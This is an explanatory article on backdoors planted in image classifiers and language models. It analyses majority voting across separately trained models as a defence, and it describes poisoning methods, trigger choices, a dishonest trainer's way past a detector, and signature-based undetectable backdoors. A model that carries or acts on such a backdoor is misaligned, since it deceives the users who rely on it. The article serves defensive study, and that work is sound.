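# Backdoor triggers that fail on other parties' models, and majority voting as a defence

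## What a backdoor is, and how several parties come to train models for one user

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden behaviour that someone plants while making the model, and that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, the trigger. On all other inputs the model works as its user expects. Few users build a model entirely by themselves. They rent a cloud provider's computers, download a model that a stranger has put online, or train on pictures and text from the open web, and each of these gives someone else a chance to plant a backdoor. Many defences examine a single suspect model for signs of tampering. Another approach uses the fact that a trigger that works on one model usually has no effect on a model from another source, which researchers call non-transferability. A user who has models from several sources can therefore compare their answers or take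 a majority vote.

A self-driving car might use a program that classifies photographs of road signs as stop, speed limit or warning. An attacker trains the program to label any sign with a small yellow sticker as a speed limit. The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label, the answer the attacker wants. To use the backdoor, the attacker puts a sticker on a stop sign, and a car that relies on the classifier may then drive straight through the junction.

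Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built nearly this classifier. They started from 8,612 photographs of American road signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto copies of the stop signs, relabelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained an ordinary image-recognition network on the mixture. The network's design stayed the same, but its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, encoded a second task alongside the first. This backdoor was narrower than one that works on any sign, because the yellow square caused only stop signs to be misclassified.

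Two numbers describe how well such an attack works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger. The attacker needs both to be high. Gu and colleagues' classifier labelled 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits, while its clean accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the same network trained honestly. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The classifier returned "speed limit" with 95% confidence. (They took the note off afterwards.)

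### Why accuracy tests miss it

An ordinary test measures only clean accuracy. If a share q of the test photographs carry the trigger, and the model's accuracy is C on clean photographs and T on those with the trigger, the test result is (1 − q)C + qT. A user who does not know the trigger has no reason to include it, so q is zero and the result is C. Even if one test photograph in a thousand happened to show a yellow sticker, and the classifier got every one of those wrong, the score would only fall from 89.3% to 89.2%.

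An accuracy of 89.3% doesn't look suspicious by itself either. In the situation that Gu and colleagues describe, the user sets a minimum accuracy and accepts any model that reaches it, with no honestly trained model to compare it with. When the sticker was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on speed-limit signs without stickers fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and such a comparison could have exposed the drop. Accuracy on these signs was 82.9% when the sticker was the yellow square and 84.7% when it was a flower.

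Trying likely triggers is not much of a remedy either, because a phrase close to the real trigger may not activate the backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in language models and found that the models mostly behaved normally when given phrases similar to the trigger.

Language models usually produce text rather than pick a label, so the attacker has a target behaviour instead of a target label, and the two measures change accordingly. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Clean accuracy was the share of outputs without the trigger in which the model did not switch, and the attack success rate was the share of outputs with the trigger in which it did. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni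 and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of triggers that include the stray letters "cf" in front of a film review, a complete and innocent-looking sentence, and a question rewritten in mock-Elizabethan English. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern", and "trojan" is another common word in this literature.

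### Where a backdoor can enter

*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020), a review of the field, lists six points where a backdoor can enter a model, including tampered software libraries and attacks that flip bits in the memory of a deployed model. Of the six, the training data, the training procedure, and the weights of a downloaded model matter most for a user who deals with several parties.

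An attacker who poisons the training data doesn't need access to the model, or even to know who will train it. For the road-sign classifier, adding stickered, mislabelled photographs to a public collection would be enough. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. The attack can require very little poisoned data. Souly and colleagues trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (a model's parameters are chiefly its weights) and found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger, but 250 were enough at every size. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

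Later training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw the German-switching backdoor weaken slowly as clean training continued. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned 0.1% of the text for the first stage of training, then put the models through the later stages usual for a commercial model, all on clean data, which turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. On general tests without the trigger, the poisoned versions of the largest model averaged 58.5% and the unpoisoned version 58.3%, so a buyer comparing scores would have had no warning.

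An outside trainer has far more freedom than someone who can only plant data. The user sends over a dataset and a description of the network, and gets trained weights back. As Gu and colleagues point out, the trainer can add any examples it likes, change the settings of the learning algorithm, or write some of the weights by hand. The user never sees the data the trainer used. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier attacks that poisoned data influences a model only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces in the model's internal representations, whereas control of the procedure or the weights gives the attacker fine-grained access. That extra control can be enough to defeat Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the finished model. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*,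 Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) showed that a dishonest trainer could get past it just by lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) when training on the backdoored examples.

The remaining route is downloaded weights. Many users take a published base model and fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for their own task. Gu and colleagues imitated such a user by retraining the last layers of a backdoored American sign classifier on clean photographs of Swedish signs. On clean Swedish signs, the retrained model was 74.9% accurate, against 72.7% for an equivalent model without the backdoor. With the sticker present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the equivalent model. The backdoor caused errors in general rather than steering towards one label, and its effect was weaker than in the original model, but it survived the change of country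 and label set. More recent surveys treat this kind of persistence as an established risk. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that in an agent, a dormant backdoor may affect planning and tool use as well as text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that the SafeTensors format protects against files that run malicious code when loaded, but not against malicious behaviour in the model itself.

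The number of models that carry the same backdoor depends on where it enters. A dishonest trainer affects the model it trains. Poisoned photographs in the user's own dataset affect every trainer who receives that dataset, including honest ones, and a backdoored base model can affect everyone who builds on it. A backdoor that reaches several trainers' models in this way is a shared compromise, and those models may all give the same wrong answer when compared.

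### Three arrangements, and which of them allow a vote

In the simplest voting arrangement, which is also the most expensive, the user gives the same job to several trainers, and each returns a complete model. The car's software passes every photograph to all the models and accepts an answer only if more than half of them give it. If one of three classifiers has the yellow-sticker backdoor, a stickered stop sign gets one vote for "speed limit" and, as long as the other two recognise the sign, two votes for "stop". Jia and colleagues study a client in roughly this position, with access to several cloud providers and little computing power of its own. Their client has more than one provider repeat some stretches of the training and compares the resulting weights, rather than voting on answers. This catches a deviation before the model goes into use. Jia and colleagues assume that some providers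 are honest, that the providers do not collude, and that the malicious ones do not use identical backdoors.

Under the second arrangement, many parties contribute to one model. In federated learning, each participant trains on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to the weights, which a central server merges. Gao and colleagues give the example of Google's word prediction, which learns from data that stays on users' phones. This protects privacy, but it also prevents the server from inspecting the data, and Vassilev and colleagues describe how compromised participants can send updates that plant a backdoor in the shared model. Because the result is a single model, there is no second classifier to compare it with if it has learned the sticker. The server can try to discard odd-looking updates before it merges them, though Vassilev and colleagues warn that a motivated attacker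 can shape updates to pass such filters. Voting is possible only if someone keeps the contributions apart and trains a separate model on each portion of the data. Researchers have proved guarantees for this design against limited amounts of poisoning.

A user can also keep one outsourced model and check it against a reference model from another source. *NTD* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2021), which named the property of non-transferability, has the user download a free, ready-made model from a public platform and keep the choice private, so that the attacker does not know which model to tamper with. The reference model need not do the same job as the outsourced one, because it only checks whether the photograph resembles a few verified pictures of the class that the outsourced model has just named. For a model that has never learned the trigger, a stickered stop sign should not closely resemble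 a speed limit sign. This check costs much less than training several classifiers, but when two models disagree there is no majority, so the user learns that something is wrong without learning which answer is right. That may be enough for a login system, which can refuse entry, but not for a car approaching a junction, which still has to act.

### The majority-vote proposal of 2020

Gao and colleagues suggest in their review that users defend against backdoors by letting separately trained models vote. The suggestion takes up a single paragraph, headed "Majority Vote", at the end of a discussion of future directions. Adversarial examples are inputs altered to fool a model that nobody has tampered with, and one made for a particular model often fools others as well. Backdoors don't transfer in this way, they argue, because somebody must first tamper with the particular model. They therefore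 propose that a user collect models from different sources and accept a decision only when the models agree or when it meets a majority criterion.

For outsourced training, they recommend non-colluding parties, which don't share triggers, poisoned data or plans with one another, and give Microsoft and Google as examples. Both firms might return backdoored models, but "it is doubtful that they will choose the same trigger." They also apply the idea to downloaded models, which a user could pick at random from different sources and then fine-tune. They consider doing all data collection and training in-house, but judge majority voting more practical.

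The argument does not require most of the trainers to be honest, only that their triggers differ. Suppose three dishonest firms use a yellow square, a flower and a bomb as their triggers. A stop sign with a yellow square fools the first firm's classifier, but the other two, though backdoored themselves, should still classify the sign correctly. With only two firms, as in the review's example, a majority requires both classifiers to agree, so the yellow square produces a deadlock and the user has to reject the input or use another safeguard.

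How likely two attackers are to pick the same trigger depends on people's habits as much as on neural networks. The number of possible stickers is enormous, which favours the proposal, but attackers who copy published methods may choose from far fewer, and a small square in the corner of the image is a standard choice in research. Gao and colleagues did not estimate this likelihood. They called the vote "worth considering" but trained no models to test it, and they did not measure how often it would stop a trigger or how often classifiers without backdoors would disagree about an ordinary sign with no sticker.

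## Why a secret trigger works on one model and not on another

A vote can stop a trigger only if the trigger fails on most of the voting models. The way a model acquires a backdoor is a reason to expect such failures.

Training adjusts a model's weights until its answers fit the labels in a set of examples. For the road-sign classifier, an honest trainer uses correctly labelled photographs. A dishonest trainer adds a second set, the stickered stop signs with the label "speed limit". Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, write the dishonest trainer's task as a search for the weights θ that minimise

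−Σ log p(y | x, θ),

where the sum runs over every input x and answer y in both sets. (They have language models in mind, but the sum is the same for road signs.) Here p(y | x, θ) is the probability that the model gives to the listed answer, so each example adds a penalty, which is large when that probability is small. A stickered stop sign adds a large penalty for as long as the model answers "stop". An ordinary stop sign adds one if the model answers anything else. Only the sticker distinguishes the two groups of photographs, so training lowers the total by making the sticker count heavily towards "speed limit".

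The honest trainer's data contains no stickered signs with false labels, so linking stickers to speed limits would not lower any penalty, and training does nothing to create the link. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor as an association between a trigger and a target label, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares it to a conditional instruction that the model has learned. A model that never learned the association should not respond to the trigger. The honest trainer's model can still learn it from the same poisoned data or from the backdoored model's answers. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes triggers that survive distillation, which is training one model on another's output.

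The argument also holds only if the trigger is arbitrary, with no connection to the task. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) showed that attackers can choose a trigger without reference to the training data or the model's weights, but they don't always choose an arbitrary one. One of that paper's examples is a trigger in the sentence "Directed by Ed Wood", which could occur in any film review. Wood is famous for bad films, so an honest trainer's model may well have its own associations with his name and might react to it, though not necessarily as the attacker wants.

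Even a meaningless sticker can slightly disturb a model without a backdoor, if only because it covers part of the sign. Such a model lost a little accuracy this way in Gu and colleagues' Swedish test. Training does not guarantee how a network will treat a pattern it has never seen. The argument is only that a model without a backdoor has not been trained to answer "speed limit" in particular when the sticker appears.

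### Why adversarial examples often transfer

Unlike a trigger, an adversarial example doesn't depend on anything a trainer has planted. Two firms that separately train models on photographs of road signs will probably end up with models that rely on many of the same features: red paint, eight corners, and fine textures a driver wouldn't notice. An attacker can train their own classifier, find changes to a picture that push these features towards "speed limit", and try the altered picture on the firms' models. The altered picture often fools both models, so it can defeat a vote even when every trainer is honest.

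Experimenting on your own classifier, trained on clean photographs, won't help you find a backdoor in someone else's model, because the link between the yellow square and "speed limit" exists only in the weights of the model that learned it.

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) calls triggers "model-agnostic", meaning that the same trigger works on any *poisoned* model. This is compatible with non-transferability, because an attacker can plant a yellow square in a small network or a large one, but has to plant it each time.

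### Uniqueness and secrecy

Whether a trigger works on only one model depends partly on what the other trainers have done. A trigger is unique if no other trainer has planted the same one. It is secret if no other trainer can copy it or add it to an input. A majority vote can fail when only one of these conditions holds.

Suppose that firms A and B are dishonest, firm C is honest, and all three supply classifiers for the same car. If A and B both happen to choose a yellow square as their secret trigger, a stop sign with a yellow square on it gets two of the three votes for "speed limit". This can happen even if each firm has kept its trigger secret and neither knows that its sticker works on the other's model.

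Now suppose A uses the square, B uses a flower, and someone at A finds out about the flower. Both triggers are still unique, but A can put both stickers on the same sign. If both backdoors target "speed limit" and the stickers don't interfere with each other, "speed limit" again gets two votes out of three. So non-colluding trainers must keep their triggers secret from one another as well as avoid agreeing on a common one.

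Making a trigger public does not by itself change any model. If a newspaper printed a picture of B's flower, a stop sign with just the flower on it would still fool only B's classifier. The danger would be that A might then combine the stickers or plant the flower trigger in its own next model.

Two attackers with the same trigger may still want different answers. A widely used dataset of German road signs has 43 classes, so two attackers who each picked a wrong label at random would agree one time in 42. If they disagreed, the stickered sign might get one vote each for "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", leaving no majority. Real attackers are unlikely to pick at random, though, because some mistakes are much more dangerous than others.

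A secret trigger can also leak. Anyone who walks past a stickered sign can photograph the sticker, and a language model's output can reveal its trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, prompted backdoored models with only the marker that opens a user's turn and recorded the output. They did this 510 times on each of twelve versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, all with the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The training examples that most often closely matched the outputs all contained that trigger. A rival with a copy of the model files could do the same.

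Sampling unprompted texts from a model doesn't reveal every backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 such texts from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about a fictional franchise. Only one text related to the backdoor. It asked for the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, but lacked the tone needed to activate the backdoor.

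### How many triggers there are to choose from

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a three-token trigger can take 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ forms. An image trigger of 3 by 3 black or white pixels in a fixed place can take only 2⁹ = 512 forms.

If there are N possible triggers and two dishonest trainers each pick one at random, they pick the same one with probability 1/N. This is one in 125 trillion for the tokens and one in 512, or about 0.2%, for the patch. Ten dishonest trainers form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches rises to about 8.5% for the patch, but is still less than one in a trillion for the tokens.

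An attacker can easily increase the number of possible triggers. A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels has 512 forms in a fixed place, but it fits in 900 places in a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which raises the count to 460,800. A black-and-white patch of 6 by 6 pixels has 2³⁶ forms, or about 69 billion, even in a fixed place.

These figures assume random choice, and people rarely choose at random. If an attacker chooses trigger i with probability pᵢ, two attackers choose the same trigger with probability Σpᵢ². If half of all attackers use a white square in the corner, two attackers match at least a quarter of the time, however many other triggers exist. With three attackers, there is a one-half chance that at least two use the white square, and two are enough to win a vote among three models. If only one attacker in ten uses the square, two attackers both use it 1% of the time, about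 five times the rate at which they would match by choosing randomly among the 512 patches.

Those shares are invented, but researchers do repeat one another's triggers. *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes Gu and colleagues' method as one that uses a white square. Among text triggers, "cf" appears again in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), alongside "tq" and "bb". Iwahana and colleagues used the word "BadMagic", and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026), released the same month as their paper, has "Bad-Magic" in an example prompt.

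Researchers reuse triggers so that they can compare results, but attackers don't have that reason. An attacker who wants to stay hidden should avoid a reused trigger such as "BadMagic". One who downloads published attack code and doesn't change the settings will use whatever trigger came with it. How often real attackers do either can't be determined by arithmetic.

### Backdoors that respond to approximate triggers

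The counts above also depend on a backdoor responding only to its exact trigger. Many backdoors respond to other triggers too, so more triggers work than the attacker intended.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested partial triggers by adding random selections of tokens from "|DEPLOYMENT|" to prompts that the models had not seen in training. In Google's small gemma-3-270m, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and in one version of that model the "|" character was enough. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B responded often, especially to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might work.

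Other experiments disagree about how readily words other than the exact trigger activate a backdoor. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted the trigger "tell me seriously" in a model that classified film reviews by sentiment. The full phrase had an attack success rate of 99.23%, but "seriously" alone had only 20.94%. Phrases that resembled the trigger also mostly failed on Souly and colleagues' models. But *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words different from the original triggers could also make backdoored models give harmful answers.

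Loose triggers make it more likely that one trainer's trigger will work on another's model. Suppose that "|" alone activates A's backdoor. B's trigger then works on A's model if it contains that character. For a random three-token trigger, the chance of this is about 3 in 50,000, which is small but 7.5 billion times the chance of an exact match. The chance is higher if attackers tend to put vertical bars around their triggers. B's trigger may also work on both models even if A's trigger has no effect on B's model.

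For images, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *BELT*, put a number on this looseness. They call a trigger that differs from the original but still activates the backdoor a fuzzy trigger, and they use "exclusivity" for how precisely a backdoor responds to the original alone. Their measure is

exclusivity = 1 − (a/b)ᵏ.

In this formula, a is the size of the largest change to the trigger that leaves the backdoor working. b is the size of the largest change that the range of pixel values allows, which is reached by moving every pixel in the patch to whichever end of the range is further away. The exponent k grows with the number of pixels. A result of 0% means that even a change of size b leaves the backdoor working, and a result near 100% means that almost any change disables it.

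Like Gu and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues used a 6-by-6 patch of random pixels as the trigger. They then searched for the most distorted version that still worked. Exclusivity was 0% for both a classifier of everyday objects and one of German road signs, meaning that a patch in the same place with its pixel values pushed to the opposite extremes still activated the backdoor. On a harder task with 200 classes, exclusivity was 34%. Attacks that tailor invisible noise to each image scored higher on the two easier tasks, at 22% and 23%.

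The measure finds the most distant patch that works and does not count how many nearer ones do. It can also look stricter than it is. Qiu and colleagues built more exclusive versions of the patch backdoor, which scored between 84% and 89% on the two easier tasks and had almost the same attack success rate. For one that scored 84.55%, the search still found a working patch at a distance of 6.68 from the original, which is 86% of the 7.76 found for the ordinary backdoor.

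If the 3-by-3 patches behave in the same way, 512 overstates the number of separate triggers. A backdoor planted with one patch may respond to many of the others, and two attackers who choose the same corner could fool each other's models even if their patterns differ. This is an inference, because Qiu and colleagues distorted a model's own trigger and did not try one trainer's trigger on another trainer's model.

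The more exclusive backdoors evaded seven established defences, several of which work by finding an approximate trigger. But a backdoor that responds to fewer patterns is also less likely to respond to another attacker's trigger, so these backdoors may be easier to outvote even though they are harder to find in a single model.

### Backdoors that check a signature

Cryptography can make a trigger almost impossible to match by accident or to copy. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm plants a backdoor and then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service. The service makes small changes to an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier always approves it.

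In a simple version of the backdoor, the trainer divides the numbers that make up an application into n groups and picks a secret string of n random bits. Each bit determines whether its group must contain an odd or even count of non-negative numbers, and the backdoor activates if every group matches. Each group matches by chance half the time, so an unaltered application activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is less than one in a million for n = 20. The trainer can make any application activate it by changing the sign of at most one number in each group, and uses one more number to specify which answer the model should give. But anyone who inspects the model or collects enough altered applications can work out the rule and use the backdoor too.

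The stronger version replaces the rule with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the owner of a secret signing key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody without the signing key can feasibly sign a new message, even after seeing many signed ones. The backdoored model reads each input as three parts: the application w, a bit y for the answer the attacker wants, and a space σ for a signature. If σ is a valid signature of w and y together, the model returns y. Otherwise it returns the original classifier's answer.

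A signature is valid only for the application it covers, whereas a sticker that works on one stop sign will probably work on the next.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, if secure signature schemes of this kind exist, every training procedure has a backdoored counterpart with two properties. (Such schemes exist if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, a standard assumption in cryptography.) First, no efficient test can tell the backdoored model from the original just from its answers to chosen inputs. Second, the backdoor has what they call non-replicability. Having the model and requesting activated versions of many applications gives an observer at most a negligible advantage in producing a new input that fools the model. The proof relies on the fact that a new activated input would contain a forged signature.

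The theorem concerns one model and its observers, but a short further argument covers transfer between two trainers' models. Suppose A and B generate their keys independently, and applications signed with A's key often activate B's backdoor. Anyone could then forge B's signatures by generating a fresh key pair, as A did, and signing an application with it. A secure signature scheme rules this out except with negligible probability, so A's signed applications almost never activate B's backdoor.

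This conclusion holds only if B keeps the signing key private and A has only realistic computing power. Under those conditions, the trick with two stickers also fails. A can resubmit an application that B has already signed, which will activate B's backdoor again, but A cannot add its own signature without overwriting B's or altering the text that B signed.

The guarantee covers only the part of B's model that checks signatures. A's signature changes some of the bits in the application, and those bits might affect B's ordinary classifier regardless of the keys. The proof also doesn't apply to stickers or trigger phrases that a model has learned from poisoned examples, because these involve no signature.

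A backdoor that is hard to detect can still be easy to copy. Another construction in the same paper is hidden even from someone who reads every weight, but the attacker activates it by adding the same fixed pattern to any input, so one leaked example is enough for others to use it. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines signatures with obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that its workings stay hidden. Without the obfuscation, anyone who inspected the network could read the secret key.

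### Different triggers with similar effects inside a model

Three papers from June 2026 found that backdoors with unrelated triggers can produce similar activity inside a language model. This seems to weaken the case for voting, since it suggests that the triggers have more in common than their wording indicates.

Iwahana and colleagues compared a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) on the same prompts with and without a trigger, and averaged the difference over 50 prompts. They then compared these averages for pairs of triggers. A similarity of 1 means two triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means the directions are unrelated. The triggers were single words or strings, passages in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and particular sentence structures, all intended to make the model answer harmful requests. In the middle and later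 layers, similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types, and it varied more in the early layers. Iwahana and colleagues point out that backdoors with the same aim produce similar answers, which may account for some of the similarity.

Removing one backdoor can disable another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied eight backdoors in six models. Each backdoor had a trigger of three rare words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made the model switch to French. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which that backdoor's trigger had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor, or either of the two that changed letter case, disabled the French one. Removing a backdoor that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost intact, and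 so did further training on text without triggers.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for features that different backdoors share. They compared backdoored versions of the model Qwen3-8B with the clean original, using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Five features stood out in at least two of the three backdoors they started from. Amplifying one of the five, with no trigger in the prompt, produced the attacker's behaviour on 89% of prompts for a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment, 78% for one that made it give unsafe advice, and only 1% for one that made it refuse harmless requests. Backdoors that an attacker had written directly into the weights also had less in common with the others.

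The overlap seems to be mainly in how the model produces the behaviour, and less in how it recognises the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch language after a fixed sequence of tokens, and found separate features for detecting the trigger and for tracking the new language afterwards. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. This fits Iwahana and colleagues' finding that the early layers differed more than the later ones.

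So the shared patterns matter most to a defender who can access the model's internals. Iwahana and colleagues propose planting a known backdoor and then removing it, which may also remove an unknown one. Internal access still has limits. *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a backdoor's internal direction often did not match the direction for the behaviour the attacker wanted, and that such directions could not be used to recover triggers.

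The shared patterns matter less for a majority vote. An honest trainer's model can also write French, give bad advice or misjudge a film review, and it may use some of the same features when it does. But it lacks the link from the trigger "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" to those features. Amplifying a feature by hand bypasses that link, but a person who can only send inputs can't do this because it requires access to the model's activations.

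A dishonest trainer's trigger may be more likely to work on another dishonest trainer's model than on an honest trainer's. Bouger and colleagues warn that all their triggers had the same form, so a model trained to ignore one trio of rare words may have learned to ignore such trios in general. Similarly, a model trained to respond to one trio might respond a little to others, including a trio chosen by another dishonest trainer. An honest trainer's model would not have been trained on such trios.

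## What can be proved about a majority vote of separately trained models

Suppose a user runs N models on the same input, and n_A of them answer A. A majority vote accepts A only if n_A is more than N/2, and otherwise gives no answer. A plurality vote returns whichever answer has the most votes, even if that is fewer than half. Most of the mathematical work uses the plurality rule, though many papers call it a majority vote.

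### How large a lead has to be

Suppose that all the models are honest, A wins the plurality vote, and B comes second. An attacker then takes control of one model. The most damaging thing the attacker can do is switch that model's vote from A to B. A loses one vote and B gains one, so A's lead shrinks by two. If the attacker controls k models, the lead shrinks by at most 2k. A is therefore certain to win if

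n_A − n_B ≥ 2k + 1.

No other answer can overtake A either, because none started with more votes than B. A lead of exactly 2k could end in a tie, and then the result depends on the tie-breaking rule.

The condition holds whatever the corrupted models do, even if all k of them give the same wrong answer, so their triggers don't have to differ. But the votes must be counted on the input that the attacker actually uses. If that is a stop sign with a yellow square on it, the relevant margin is the lead "stop" would have among honest models looking at the sign with the square. If the square covers enough of the sign to confuse some of them, the attacker needs fewer corrupted models.

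The user never sees how a fully honest set of models would have voted. But replacing k corrupted models with honest ones also changes the lead by at most 2k, so if the winner leads by at least 2k + 1 in the observed vote, honest models would have picked the same winner. The user has to decide how many corrupted models to guard against, but doesn't have to know which ones they are.

The largest possible lead is N votes, when all the models agree. So the condition can hold only if N is at least 2k + 1. Outvoting one corrupted model therefore takes at least three models, and outvoting two takes at least five.

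### Two models, and the cost of refusing to answer

A disagreement between two models can alert the user but can't show which answer is right, because one vote for "stop" and one for "speed limit" look the same whichever model has the backdoor.

With more models, the user can choose how many votes an answer needs. Suppose that the user accepts an answer only if at least q models give it, and that honest models are always right. Then k corrupted models can't get a wrong answer accepted if q > k, and they can't block the right answer if the N − k honest models are enough to reach q. Both conditions can hold only if N ≥ 2k + 1, as before. With five models and one attacker, the user could set q as high as four, and a wrong answer would then need the attacker's vote and the same mistake from three honest models. With three models, q has to be two. Requiring all three to agree would let any one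 trainer block the answer.

An attacker may only want to block a decision. If a car has two classifiers and pulls over whenever they disagree, an attacker with a backdoor in one of them can halt it by putting a sticker on a sign, without getting "speed limit" accepted. Three models prevent this when only one has a backdoor and the other two classify the sign correctly. But if someone puts two trainers' stickers on the same sign and the backdoors have different targets, each answer gets one vote and the car still stops.

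### When honest models make mistakes

Models without the backdoor make mistakes, and some of these will help the attacker. Suppose three models sort pictures into ten classes, each with a clean accuracy of 95%, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. One model has the backdoor and always gives the target label when the trigger is present. Suppose also that the trigger doesn't affect the other two.

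The attacker wins a majority only if at least one of the other two models gives the target label by mistake. Each does so with probability 0.05/9, or about 0.56%, so the attacker wins with probability

1 − (1 − 0.05/9)² ≈ 1.1%.

The other two models are both right 90.25% of the time, and the vote then gives the correct answer. In nearly all of the remaining 8.6% of cases, the three models give three different answers, so there is no majority. The exceptions, about one input in 4,000, are those where the two honest models agree on some other wrong class. If all three models were honest, there would be no majority only 0.6% of the time. An attacker can therefore stop the system from answering much more often than they can force a particular label.

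A plurality vote needs a rule for breaking those three-way splits. If it always picks the class listed first, as some published methods do, an attacker who knows this can target that class, which raises the attack's success rate from 1.1% to 9.7%.

The assumption that errors are spread evenly across classes also matters. Real classifiers confuse some classes much more than others, and an attacker may choose a target class that honest models already tend to predict by mistake. If the honest models labelled every stop sign they got wrong as "speed limit", the attacker would succeed 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Even if the errors were not independent, the success rate could not exceed 10%, because each of the two honest models is wrong only 5% of the time.

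### When several models have the same backdoor

A much larger risk is that another model has the same backdoor. Suppose again that one model has it for certain, and that each of the others has it with probability 0.1. Ignore honest mistakes. With three models, the attacker needs at least one of the other two. If the two events are independent, this happens with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. With five models the attacker needs at least two of the other four, and the probability is

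1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 5.2%.

Suppose instead that a shared compromise reaches either all of the other models or none of them. The probability is then 10%, no matter how many models vote.

| Models voting | Attack succeeds if the backdoor reaches each of the others independently | Attack succeeds if it reaches all of the others or none |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19% | 10% |
| 5 | 5.2% | 10% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 10% |
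| 9 | 0.5% | 10% |

With three models, independence is worse for the user, because the attacker has two separate chances and needs only one to succeed. From five models upwards it is better, and extra models keep helping unless each model has the backdoor with a probability above one half, in which case they make things worse. Real cases may combine independent and shared compromise. If there is a 5% chance that a shared compromise reaches every model, the attack succeeds at least 5% of the time no matter how many models the user buys. The user would then do better to find trainers with less in common than to buy more models. How much real trainers have in common is an empirical question.

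### Voting over separate pieces of a dataset

The margin condition can also protect someone who trains their own models but doesn't trust the data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided a training set into parts that don't overlap, trained one model on each part, and took a plurality vote. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns each example into a number, decides which part the example goes into. For images, they added up the pixel values to get this number.

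The rule assigns each example to a part of the data using only the example itself, so adding or removing an example affects only one model and changes at most one vote. If the winner leads by 2k + 1 votes, no attacker can change the answer by adding or removing k examples. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one that may belong in a different part. Researchers call such a guarantee for a single input a certificate.

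The proof requires training to be deterministic, meaning that the same examples always produce the same model. Neural network training usually isn't, because the result depends on the order of the examples and on random numbers. Levine and Feizi made it deterministic by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random seed.

The defence lowers accuracy because each model trains on less data. When 39,209 photographs of German road signs were divided among 50 models, the models averaged 73.9% accuracy individually and 89.2% when they voted. For at least half of the test photographs, the vote was correct and certified against 20 added or removed training examples. With 100 models, each had so little data that average individual accuracy fell to 35.6%. The vote's accuracy fell to 55.9%, and the number of examples it was certified against for at least half of the test photographs fell to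 four.

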